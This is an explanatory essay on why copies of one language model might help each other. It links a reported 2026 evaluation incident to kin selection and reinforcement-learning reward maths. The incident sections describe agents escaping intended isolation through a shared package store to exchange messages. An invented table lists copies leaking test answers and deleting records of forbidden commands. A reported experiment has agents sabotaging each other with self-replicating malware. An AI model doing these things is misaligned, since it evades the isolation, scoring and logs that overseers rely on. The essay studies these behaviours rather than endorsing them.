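# Unintended cooperation among copies of the same AI model

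## How one model runs as many agents, and what counts as helping

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and a company can run the same file on thousands of computers at once. Each running copy can work as an agent, which receives a task and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. Unintended cooperation among copies happens when developers set agents with the same weights to work separately, but the agents help one another without anyone having planned it.

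The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of its models with tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each agent had its own task, budget and score. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of them then ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. This is odd behaviour for a system whose training rewards high scores. One agent observed, in the investigators' paraphrase, that the signal it was setting up helped the others and not itself.

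### One set of weights, many agents

A model's weights determine how it responds to any given text. Running the model doesn't change them, so a developer can load them onto as many machines as it can pay for. A copy, or instance, is one of several agents running on the same weights. Copies differ because each reads different text, which includes its instructions, the results of its commands, and its earlier reasoning. This text, called the context, is a copy's only memory unless someone gives it a place to keep notes. A model also picks its words partly at random, so even two copies with identical instructions soon act differently. One might search the web while the other reads source code.

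In Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem*, "the AI" could mean either a single conversational instance or all the instances of one set of weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* makes finer distinctions, since two outputs can come from the same weights without sharing a context, a memory or a reward. Copies in a large test run share weights. They also tend to have the same role in training, because the developer has scored them all in the same way on the same sort of task. However, they do not share a memory, and each copy gets its own score.

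Copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to share habits. If one copy tends to search the shared file store when it gets stuck, the others probably do too, and there is a fair chance that one of them will read a note left there. The environment the copies run in matters as much. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment in which every run had its own container, a sealed-off virtual computer. But many of these containers relied on one internal package service, Artifactory, to install software, and many used the same login. Agents that couldn't communicate directly could therefore all write in one place and read what others had written. Once agents do that, their memories are no longer fully separate.

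Copies of the same model do not always cooperate. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents into one codebase and told some to convert it to one programming language and others to convert it to another. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. Shared weights alone therefore can't fully explain the helping in July.

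### What reinforcement learning strengthens

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one of them. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a language model is itself the policy, so training the model means training the policy.

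An episode is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the instructions to the final score, which is called the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), an episode is a single reply, with the reward at the end. An agent's episode is longer, a series of turns in which the agent sees something, responds, and sees what happened as a result. A reward that depends only on the agent's own result is an individual reward.

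Training aims to raise the reward that the model can expect on average, $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. In the notation of *R³L* (2026), slightly simplified, the direction in which to move the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token the model produced at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that came before it, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability gives the change to the weights that would make the same choice more likely next time. The advantage, $A_t$, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Training moves the weights along the gradient if $A_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

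Suppose sixteen copies of a model attempt the same programming task and four pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method calculates each agent's advantage as its score minus that average, which gives +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. If three of the passing agents and two of the failing ones read the project's test files before writing any code, the advantages of those five agents sum to 3 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.75. Because the sum is positive, training will make the model read the test files first more often.

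Suppose one of the passing agents and three of the failing ones left a note for the next agent. Leaving notes was equally common among passes and failures, so the sum is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. In a real batch, chance would make the sum positive or negative, but these effects average out over many batches. If writing the note took time that the agent needed for its own task, note-writers would fail more often, and training would slowly remove the habit.

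*Different senses* describes a similar case, a game in which one model plays red, blue and green, and each colour's moves earn only that colour's reward. Training therefore doesn't directly reward red for helping green, even though the same network plays both. The July agents contradicted the expectation that agents rewarded separately won't learn to help each other.

Training combines the updates from all sixteen attempts into one set of weights, which every copy uses at the start of the next round. If one agent stumbles on a behavior in a successful episode, all the copies become very slightly more likely to repeat it.

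### Why so many copies meet the same task

The method in the example works by comparing several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports that one model was trained on 16 answers to each of 32 questions at a time, or 512 answers per step. The software generated 8,192 answers at a time, then split them into steps. These were answers to questions rather than long agent runs, but with agents the same procedure puts 16 copies to work on each task, often at the same time.

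Testing also puts many copies to work at the same time, for other reasons. A shared evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tasks with standard instructions, a standard working environment and automatic checking, so that developers can compare models on equal terms. The suite in the July incident, *ExploitGym* (2026), has 898 tasks, each built on a real software vulnerability that the agent must turn into a working attack. OpenAI ran several models on it with varying budgets, and many agents worked for days, so running them one after another would have been impractical. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents at tens of thousands at least. If OpenAI spread even twenty thousand evenly across the tasks, each task had more than twenty agents. Agents that met others with the same task called them "exact duplicates".

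The score changes the model's weights in training but not in evaluation, where the developer uses it to learn what the model can do and what safeguards it needs. The July evaluation therefore cannot have trained its agents to help each other. Either the model already tended to do so, because of the text it first learned from or earlier reinforcement learning, or the agents arrived at the behaviour during the evaluation from what they read.

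Training and evaluation can look much alike to an agent. OpenAI used its containers for both, and in both the agent has a task and expects a score. A model does what was rewarded in training, whether or not it is still rewarded. The two settings aren't fully separate, either. Anderson expects accounts of the July incident to end up in the text that future models learn from, so behaviour in an evaluation may indirectly affect the weights of later models.

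### Subagents and agents with a score of their own

Developers often want agents to work for one another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical arrangement, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents in parallel. The lead agent gives each subagent an objective, a format for the results, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task. Each subagent searches in its own context and sends back its findings, which the lead agent combines. In one configuration, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, so the subagents were copies of one another but not of the lead agent.

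A subagent of this kind loses nothing by helping the lead agent. It doesn't submit its own answer to the user's question, and it has no separate score to gain by ignoring the lead agent. If it spends its whole budget on an approach that fails and reports the failure, it has done its job. An agent with its own task and score does lose something, because helping another agent leaves it less time for its own task.

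The same weights can fill both roles. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that most of OpenAI's training and evaluation settings are meant to isolate agents, while a fraction allow them to delegate work and talk to one another. A model trained in both kinds of setting may behave like a subagent on a task where it has its own score. Training can make the distinction even less clear by giving several agents one shared score, called a team reward, so that an agent can raise its own reward by helping a teammate.

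### Three questions about an act of help

Here, helping means an action that benefits another agent's episode and either brings the helper no direct gain or leaves it worse off. This definition concerns effects on episodes, not feelings or motives. The overseer means the people who supervise the agents and the automated systems that act for them, such as monitors and scorers. Whether an action is helping, whether the developers intended it, and whether it works against the overseer are separate questions whose answers vary independently, as these invented cases show.

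| Invented case | Helps another agent at no gain to the helper? | Intended by the developers? | Against an overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agent asks a subagent to check a list of dates, and the subagent returns the corrections. | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent repairs a software package that would not install and leaves the repair in a shared store, where copies on other tasks pick it up. | Yes | No | No |
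| An agent finds the answers to a test and posts them for copies that have yet to finish. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researchers train copies to cover for one another, in order to find out whether a monitor notices. | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Two agents swap tips about a slow server, and both finish sooner. | No, both gain | No | No |
| An agent deletes the record of its own forbidden command. | No | No | Yes |

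The repaired package and the leaked answers would look much the same in a log, since in both cases an agent writes something into a shared store, unasked, and goes back to work. The overseer loses nothing from the repaired package and might well have approved it, but the leaked answers leave it unable to tell which agents can do the task. Collusion is coordination between agents against the interests of an overseer, or of anyone else who has not agreed to it. Agents can collude without thinking about the overseer at all, for example if one posts the answers only to be useful.

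An agent may give up much more or less than it thinks it is giving up. Several of the agents that volunteered in July believed that their score was already lost, because they had seen the answer to their task by illegitimate means and expected the scorer to disqualify them. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one of them reasoned. This belief was false. Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that its scorer made no such check, so these agents could have received full marks by submitting the answer they held. The sacrifice was therefore small by the agents' own estimate but large in points, and anyone trying to explain the behaviour has to decide which measure the explanation is about.

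Whether cooperation is unintended depends on the setting, not on whether the agents were trained to cooperate. OpenAI trains agents to communicate on a common task and holds that such communication is "not problematic behavior on its own". In July, agents with different tasks used this ability in a way OpenAI had not intended, through a channel it had not provided and in a test meant for isolated agents.

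## Kin selection: why relatives help one another in nature

Animals help others at a cost to themselves. A worker ant, for example, raises the queen's young and often has none of its own. Natural selection spreads traits that lead individuals to have more offspring, so a trait that leads an individual to have none should disappear. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) traces the usual explanation back to Darwin, who suggested that workers' traits could spread if they benefited the relatives in the colony that do breed.

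The British biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into mathematics in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). He began with parental care, which biologists could already explain. A gene that makes a bird feed its chicks can spread because each chick has a one-half chance of carrying the same gene. Each of the bird's full siblings has that chance too, so a gene for feeding siblings should also be able to spread. Biologists call this kin selection, meaning natural selection that depends on how relatives affect one another.

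### Hamilton's rule

A gene for helping spreads when

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. For family members, relatedness is the chance that the recipient inherited the helper's gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose an animal dies to save four siblings, and that each of the five would otherwise have had the same number of offspring. Counting in lives, $c$ is 1, $b$ is 4 and $r$ is 1/2, so $rb$ is 2. The death removes one carrier of the gene and saves two on average, so the gene spreads. With two siblings the gene would break even, which is why Hamilton wrote that animals governed by their genes would die for more than two brothers, but never for one. The gene must also stay inactive in most of its carriers, for example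 by acting only in the sibling nearest the predator, because it would not be passed on if every carrier died young.

The rule follows from comparing carriers of the gene with non-carriers. Suppose each animal has one partner, and only carriers help their partners. A carrier loses $c$ offspring by helping, and any animal gains $b$ offspring if its partner is a carrier. Let $x$ be the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier, and $y$ the chance that a non-carrier's partner is one. Carriers then have, on average, $b(x-y) - c$ more offspring than non-carriers, where $x-y$ is the relatedness. The gene spreads if $b(x-y) > c$.

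If the partners are full siblings, half of a carrier's siblings inherited the same copy of the gene. The other half are like random members of the population, so if 20% of the population carries the gene, 20% of them do too. That makes $x$ equal to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A non-carrier's sibling can carry the gene only in the second way, so $y$ is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The difference is 0.5, which is the relatedness of full siblings.

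This derivation counts the help each animal receives. Hamilton also devised a measure that counts the help it gives, which he called inclusive fitness. This is the animal's own reproduction, excluding the effects of its neighbours' help or harm, plus its effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. Counting both the help given and the help received is a mistake. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show that for full siblings the correct condition is $b/2 > c$, but double counting gives $b > c$. If an animal gives up two offspring so that its sibling can have three more, double counting predicts that the gene will spread, but it will die out.

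### Relatedness is measured against the average

Members of one species share the great majority of their genes, but this does not make them all close relatives, because a gene that everybody carries gives no reason to help one individual over another. In the example above, a random animal had a 20% chance of carrying the gene and a carrier's sibling had a 60% chance. Relatedness is how far the sibling's chance lies from the population average towards certainty, which here is one half. A random member of the population has a relatedness of zero, however similar the two animals look. Relatedness can even be negative, as Gardner and West explain, if the recipient is less likely than average to carry the gene.

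Statisticians would call relatedness a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts a partner's genes from one's own. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives the rule in this form. Let $p_i$ be 1 if animal $i$ carries the gene and 0 if it doesn't, let $q_i$ be the same for its partner, and let its number of offspring be

$$w_i = \alpha - c\,p_i + b\,q_i + \varepsilon_i$$

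where $\alpha$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is chance. An equation published by George Price in 1970 gives the change in the gene's frequency, $\Delta\bar{p}$, from the covariance between carrying the gene and having offspring. If offspring carry the same genes as their parents, with $\bar{w}$ as the average number of offspring,

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{p} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,p) = (rb - c)\,\mathrm{Var}(p), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

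The bracket contains Hamilton's rule. The variance outside it measures how much the animals differ in whether they carry the gene. It is 0.25 when half the population carries the gene, about 0.01 when 99% do, and zero when everybody does. At that point the gene's frequency can't change, however large the benefit or the cost. Relatedness is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, because the average chance of carrying the gene is already 100%.

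Selection needs variation to act on, so it isn't maintaining help in a population of identical individuals, even if all of them help. A mutant that doesn't help would restore variation, but Hamilton warned that his coefficients do not apply to brand-new mutations, since the mutant's relatives mostly lack the new gene. Copies of a language model that run on the same weights are also identical, so setting relatedness, $r$, to 1 is not enough to apply Hamilton's rule to them unless training supplies some variation.

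### Clones: body cells and soldier aphids

Members of a clone can have a relatedness of one as long as the population also contains genetically different clones. Help can then spread whenever it increases the recipient's reproduction by more than it reduces the helper's. In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton took the cells of a body as the clearest case. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but the egg or sperm cells it protects carry the same genes because all the body's cells descend from one fertilised egg.

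The green alga *Volvox* lives as a ball of roughly 10,000 cooperating cells, which one cell produces in about 14 rounds of division. Its relative *Chlamydomonas* can also reproduce by dividing, but its cells live singly and compete with one another. Hamilton offered several reasons for the difference. Supposedly clonal populations often mix several clones or reproduce sexually from time to time. Mutations also accumulate, although at a typical rate the descendants of one cell would need more than 30,000 generations to become as distantly related as siblings. And a selfish mutation has an immediate advantage, even if it later harms the cells that inherit it. In cancer, for example, a line of mutated cells multiplies and harms the rest of the body, then usually dies with it.

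Aphids are a better test than cells because they are clonal animals that can walk away from each other. *Pemphigus spyrothecae* lives in galls, hollow growths that it causes on poplar trees. Some of the young are soldiers, which defend the gall but reproduce less as a result. *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid* reports that soldiers gather around the opening, where they fight predators and clean the gall, while mature breeding aphids stay farthest from the opening. There is also good evidence that the soldiers repair holes in the gall.

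High relatedness doesn't guarantee this kind of help. According to *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*, social life has evolved at least 17 times in aphids, far more often than in ants or termites, yet only about 1% of aphid species are social. Clonal reproduction seems to make soldiers easier to evolve, but in most aphid species the benefit to relatives evidently doesn't outweigh what the soldiers would lose. Galls may partly explain why some species have soldiers, because a gall is worth defending and a few soldiers can hold its entrance.

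Clonal animals do not always live among their own clone. Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, genotyped 370 aphids from bamboo leaves in Taiwan and found 107 clones. Average relatedness on a leaf was 0.76, with some leaves near zero and others at one. The aphids butt heads over feeding sites, and 56% of the duels were between clone-mates. Relatedness had no detectable effect on whom they fought, how long the fight lasted or who won. The older aphid usually won, and the researchers suggest that duels are a low-effort way for young aphids to give up a site to older kin that are closer to breeding. If so, the benefit depends on most neighbours being relatives, because the aphids don't seem to distinguish kin from non-kin.

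### How help reaches relatives, and how cheats exploit it

The simplest way to help relatives is to help whoever is nearby, which works when animals stay close to where they were born and their neighbours tend to be kin. Tree-nesting noddies, a kind of tern, don't recognise their own chicks at any age, and have little need to, since the chicks can't wander into another nest. Sooty terns nest on the ground and learn to know their young within about four days. Herring gulls accept a strange chick during the first two or three days after hatching but drive it away by the end of the first week, when their own chicks have started to move about. Hamilton collected these observations from earlier naturalists and argued that recognition evolves where indiscriminate care would go to strangers.

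Cuckoos exploit the rule of helping whoever is nearby by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. The host feeds the chick because it is in the nest. Hamilton noted that gulls will sit on very crude imitation eggs, whereas birds that suffer from cuckoos are much better at telling eggs apart. Recognition is imperfect even where it would be useful. Emperor penguins that have lost a chick will readily adopt another, which Hamilton considered an awkward case for his theory.

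Some animals recognise relatives by comparing features such as smell with their own. This works because animals that share the smell are likely to be family, and so to share many other genes, including any gene for helping. Hamilton imagined a gene, or a tight cluster of genes, that would make its carriers help each other even if they are not family. It would give them a visible mark and make them notice and help others that have it. Richard Dawkins later suggested a green beard as the mark, so such genes are called green-beard genes. Two carriers could be strangers with little else in common, but their relatedness at that gene would be 1.

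Biologists long doubted that green-beard genes existed, but Gardner and West list several. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, cells with the *csa* gene stick to each other and form a joint fruiting body, which leaves out cells that lack the gene. In the red fire ant, workers with one variant of the *Gp-9* gene use smell to identify queens without it, and behead them. This green-beard gene harms non-carriers instead of helping carriers.

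A carrier can also offer help to everybody in a form that only other carriers can use. The bacterium *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* does this with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that makes infected plants produce a food only bacteria with the plasmid can digest. Carriers bear the cost whoever is nearby, so the gene spreads only if $b/c > 1/p$, where $p$ is the share of carriers in a well-mixed population. If 1% are carriers, the benefit must be more than a hundred times the cost. A green-beard gene that helps only on meeting another carrier needs only $b > c$, because its carriers bear the cost only when they help another carrier.

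An animal can have a green beard without the helping behaviour. Gardner and West call such cheats "falsebeards", which receive help and give none. If a mutation can separate the mark from the helping, falsebeards spread whether helpers are common or rare. Most of the known green beards are in microbes, possibly because a single molecule there can both mark a cell and provide the help. For example, a cell can't easily fake a sticky surface without sticking to other cells.

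### Reciprocity, by-products and groups

Unrelated animals cooperate too. To help explain why, Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, uses the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule to separate explanations in which the helper loses offspring over its lifetime from those in which it gains them. Kin selection can explain a lifetime loss. In reciprocity, the helper gives something up now but gets more back later, as when two monkeys take turns grooming each other. The partners needn't be related, but they must usually meet again, and an animal that takes without giving must sooner or later stop receiving.

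A by-product benefit requires neither relatives nor returned help. When a male lion roars to keep intruders out of its territory, other males in the group benefit as well, but the roaring would benefit the lion even if they did not. An observer who sees only one moment of an interaction can easily confuse these kinds of cooperation. A useful test is to change the partner or remove the chance of returned help, and see whether the behaviour continues over time.

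Group selection is harder to separate from kin selection, because the two can describe the same events. Suppose there are two groups of ten animals, one with eight helpers and one with two. Without helping, each animal would have ten offspring. Each helper gives up one and adds half an offspring to every member of its group, including itself. In the first group, helpers have 13 offspring each and the others have 14. In the second, helpers have 10 and the others have 11. Helpers have fewer offspring than the others in both groups, yet their share of all offspring rises from 50% to almost 52%, because the group with more helpers produces more young.

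Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average helper lives in a group that is 68% helpers, and the average non-helper in one that is 32% helpers, so relatedness is the difference, 0.36, when each animal counts as a member of its own group. With a total benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, $rb$ is 1.8. This exceeds the cost because helpers live together, so helping spreads. Birch treats the two approaches as rival ways of organising explanations, and points out that the group version, at least as Price developed it, needs a population that divides into distinct groups. Neither approach supports the older idea that animals generally act for the good of the species, since selfish individuals would spread within a well-mixed species no matter how much this harmed it.

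### The dispute since 2010

The main test of kin selection has been eusociality, in which workers give up reproduction to raise others' young, as in ants, termites and some bees and wasps. Hamilton noticed that in ants, bees and wasps a male passes identical genes to all his daughters. Full sisters therefore have a relatedness of 3/4, higher than the 1/2 between a mother and her daughter, so a female might gain more by raising sisters than by breeding. This explanation had problems from the start, because a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4 and honeybee queens mate with many males. With eight equally successful fathers, average relatedness among sisters falls to about 0.31.

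In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson published a paper in *Nature* that questioned whether inclusive fitness had much value in explaining social behaviour, and offered their own model of eusociality. Wilson had been one of Hamilton's leading supporters (Woodford, 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). The paper drew several critical replies, one of which 137 biologists signed.

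Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, examined the new model. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, objected that this reply distorted the 2010 argument. By then the two sides were closer than their language suggested. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, understood Nowak and Allen to mean that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial, and answered that this follows directly from Hamilton's rule. Aphids fit both descriptions, since they are all clonal but only a few species have soldiers.

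A deeper disagreement concerns what the rule can explain. Its regression form always gets the direction of change right, but only because it calculates $b$ and $c$ from a change that has already happened. Birch compares this to saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 electoral votes, which is true but doesn't help forecast the result. The calculated values can also be misleading. If a gene made animals seek out successful companions, the regression would show a benefit from associating with carriers, even though the carriers had helped nobody. Birch accepts these criticisms but still defends the rule as a way to classify explanations, and notes that both sides agree kin selection occurs.

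The simple rule also assumes that benefits add up, which they often don't. Two animals may be able to drive off a predator that neither could face alone. Van Veelen handles such cases by adding terms to the rule. Suppose helping costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3 only if both partners help. Among unrelated partners, helping then spreads if more than a third of the population helps and declines if less than a third does. One fixed benefit and one fixed cost can't describe this, because the outcome depends on how common helpers are. Allen (2025), who had criticized inclusive fitness, welcomed the result in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*. He pointed out that the extended rule still doesn't predict what selection will do, but that its terms describe the interaction better.

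In November 2026 Wild and West defended Hamilton's measure, inclusive fitness, against a newer proposal by Lutz Fromhage and colleagues to replace it with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the offspring an animal has thanks to others' help. They argue that the replacement brings back double counting, and that ordinary inclusive fitness can handle benefits that don't simply add together if selection is weak or the model includes the interaction. Biologists still dispute whether inclusive fitness is the best account of what organisms evolve to maximise, but the effect of helping relatives on gene frequencies does not depend on the answer.

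### What the rule needs

Helping can evolve by kin selection only if individuals differ in their inherited tendency to help. A soldier aphid and its breeding sister have the same genes, so they don't differ in this way. The relevant difference is between clones that produce soldiers and clones that don't. If a single clone took over the species, its soldiers could still defend galls, but selection could no longer favor it over clones without soldiers, because there would be none.

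The help must also go to carriers of the same variant more often than it would by chance. Overall genetic similarity doesn't guarantee this, because two nearly identical clone-mates can differ in the gene that makes a cell cooperate. It isn't required either, since two amoebae with the *csa* gene can benefit each other while differing elsewhere in their DNA.

Finally, the recipients' success has to increase the family's share of the next generation. It may not if relatives compete for the same few places. Suppose a breeder keeps exactly two chicks from every nest, however many survive. A chick that gives up food to save its siblings then does not increase its family's share, because any extra survivor the breeder keeps takes a sibling's place.

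## When reinforcement learning rewards an agent for helping a copy

A reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens an action according to a particular score, and with individual reward that score is the acting agent's own. So although copies of a language model share all their weights, reinforcement learning does not necessarily favour helping among them the way kin selection favours helping among relatives.

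### Which score strengthens which action

The usual rule for changing the weights, the policy gradient, goes back to a 1992 paper by the computer scientist Ronald Williams. For $N$ copies that run side by side, each with an individual reward, it is

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\,(R_i - B)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

This is the earlier formula for $g$, the direction in which training moves the weights $\theta$, now summed over the agents $i$ as well as the steps $t$ of each agent's episode. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of the token $y_{i,t}$ after the text $h_{i,t}$, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage is now written as agent $i$'s reward $R_i$ minus a baseline $B$, the score that the algorithm compares the reward with.

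For a single agent, the formula follows from the definition of an average. The expected reward is the sum, over every possible episode $\tau$, of the episode's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

The second equation uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's tokens and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. Only the terms for the agent's own tokens remain, each multiplied by the episode's reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the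 average direction.

Now suppose two copies run together and the first can help the second. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the summed gradients of each agent's tokens. If training aimed to raise the combined score, the same derivation would give

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_1+R_2] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1G_1 + R_2G_2 + R_2G_1 + R_1G_2\right]$$

Individual reward keeps $R_1G_1$ and $R_2G_2$ and leaves out the other two terms. One of these, $R_2G_1$, would reinforce helping because it credits the helper's actions with the recipient's reward. The recipient's success still changes the weights the two share, but it reinforces what the recipient did, such as reading a message and using its advice.

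*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment that isolates this effect. The experimenters told the language model Kimi K2.6 that it was playing against another copy of itself, which had read the same prompt. Cooperating in effect meant giving up one point to give the other player two. If both players cooperated, each got 1 point. If both defected, each got 0. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the defector got 2. The experimenters ran 16 attempts at each prompt, graded each attempt by its average result against the other 15, and subtracted the group's average grade from each attempt's grade.

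If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator's grade is about −0.07 and a defector's about 1.07. The group average is 0.5, so their advantages are −0.57 and +0.57, and training weakens cooperation even though everyone would do better in a group of cooperators. If all 16 cooperate, every advantage is zero, so training does nothing to protect cooperation if a defector later appears. Before training, Kimi never answered yes when asked whether cooperating in such a game was irrational. After 70 training steps, it answered yes in 18 of 20 trials. The experimenters warn that the pressure may be much weaker and noisier in more general settings, but the experiment shows that training can turn copies against cooperation even when they know they are copies. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models (2025)* also found that simple multi-agent reinforcement learning consistently made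 language models greedy in games where private and joint interests conflict.

### Evolution strategies score whole variants

Some training methods do credit the helper. In evolution strategies, a developer adds small random changes to the parameters to make many variants, runs each variant, and moves the parameters towards the variants that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n}F_k\,\epsilon_k$$

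Here $\epsilon_k$ is the random change that produced variant $k$, $F_k$ is that variant's score, $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, $n$ is the number of variants and $\alpha$ sets how far the parameters move. The formula doesn't include individual actions, so it doesn't matter which agent took which action.

Suppose the developer runs several copies of each variant together and adds up their scores to get $F_k$. When one copy helps another, the helper's loss and the recipient's gain both count towards the same $F_k$, so a greater inclination to help spreads whenever the gain exceeds the loss. This is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of one, because the help always goes to a copy of the same variant. The variants still differ from each other, as selection requires. If the developer instead mixed a large number of variants at random and scored each copy separately, helpers would usually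 help copies of other variants, and relatedness would be close to zero.

In policy-gradient training, all the copies in a batch normally have the same weights, so there are no variants to select among. Kin selection requires helpers to be more likely than others to receive help. The copies sample their tokens independently, so one that happens to help is no more likely than any other to be helped.

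### One act of help under three scoring rules

The following example is an original calculation with invented numbers. Eight copies attempt the same task and would all get the same score without help. One stops to help another, which lowers the helper's score by 0.1 points and raises the recipient's by 0.5. The other six neither give nor receive help.

With a fixed baseline, the algorithm subtracts the same number from every score, regardless of how the other attempts turned out. If that number is the score without help, the helper's advantage is −0.1 and the recipient's is +0.5. Training then makes the helper's decision to help less likely and whatever the recipient did more likely.

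Group-relative methods take the baseline from the group's scores. *Mosaic (2026)* explains that this replaces the learned critic, a model that older methods train to predict the score. In the example, the total score rises by 0.4 and the average of the eight by 0.05. The helper's advantage is therefore −0.1 − 0.05 = −0.15, the recipient's is +0.45 and each bystander's is −0.05. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

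| Scoring rule | Helper | Recipient | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Group-relative advantage, same task | −0.15 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Group-relative advantage, different tasks | −0.0875 | +0.4375 | +0.0125 on the helper's task, −0.0625 on the recipient's |
| Team reward, fixed baseline | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

The group average makes helping a rival at the same task worse for the helper, because the recipient's success raises the average against which the helper is judged. With cost $c$ and benefit $b$, the helper's advantage is $-(7c+b)/8$, so more useful help brings a larger penalty. If the help were worth a full point to the recipient, the helper's advantage would fall to about −0.21. In kin selection terms, the effect is equivalent to a relatedness of −1/7 between helper and recipient.

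If the two agents are working on different tasks, each with its own group of eight, the recipient's success no longer raises the helper's baseline. The helper's loss of 0.1 lowers its own group's average by 0.0125, so its advantage is −0.1 + 0.0125 = −0.0875. In the other group, the recipient's advantage is 0.5 − 0.0625 = +0.4375. Training therefore penalizes helping a copy on another task less than helping one on the same task, but the helper's advantage is still negative, so training still weakens the behavior.

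A team reward makes the helper's advantage positive instead of negative. If the algorithm adds the helper's and recipient's scores and gives both agents the total, each has an advantage of +0.4 over the fixed baseline, whether their tasks are the same or different. A group average can also give the helper a positive advantage if it is taken over whole teams. If the eight copies form four pairs and one copy helps its partner, that pair's total is 0.4 and the average across pairs is 0.1. The helper and the recipient then each get an advantage of +0.3, and the other six copies each get −0.1.

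The reward can reinforce helping even if it gives the recipient's score a fairly small weight. If the helper's reward is its own score plus a fraction $w$ of the recipient's, its advantage over the fixed baseline is $-0.1 + 0.5w$, which is positive when $w$ is above 0.2.

Team rewards are a noisy way to teach helping, though. Suppose nine agents share one total, and each passes or fails independently with even odds. The standard deviation of the total is 1.5 points, almost four times the 0.4 that the help added, so a team will often do badly despite the help or well without it. An agent that did nothing useful also gets the same reward as the teammate that contributed most. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists such free-riding among the recurring failures of shared rewards.

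### How individual reward can still teach helping

An agent may help other copies as a side effect of helping itself. Agents on long tasks often write notes to a file because their context can't hold everything. If writing a note lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points and using it later raises the score by 0.2, the agent gains 0.1 overall and training strengthens note-writing. If the file is in a shared store, other copies may read the note too. This isn't yet helping in the sense used here, since the writer gains from it. But the model may keep writing notes when only other copies will use them, which does count as helping.

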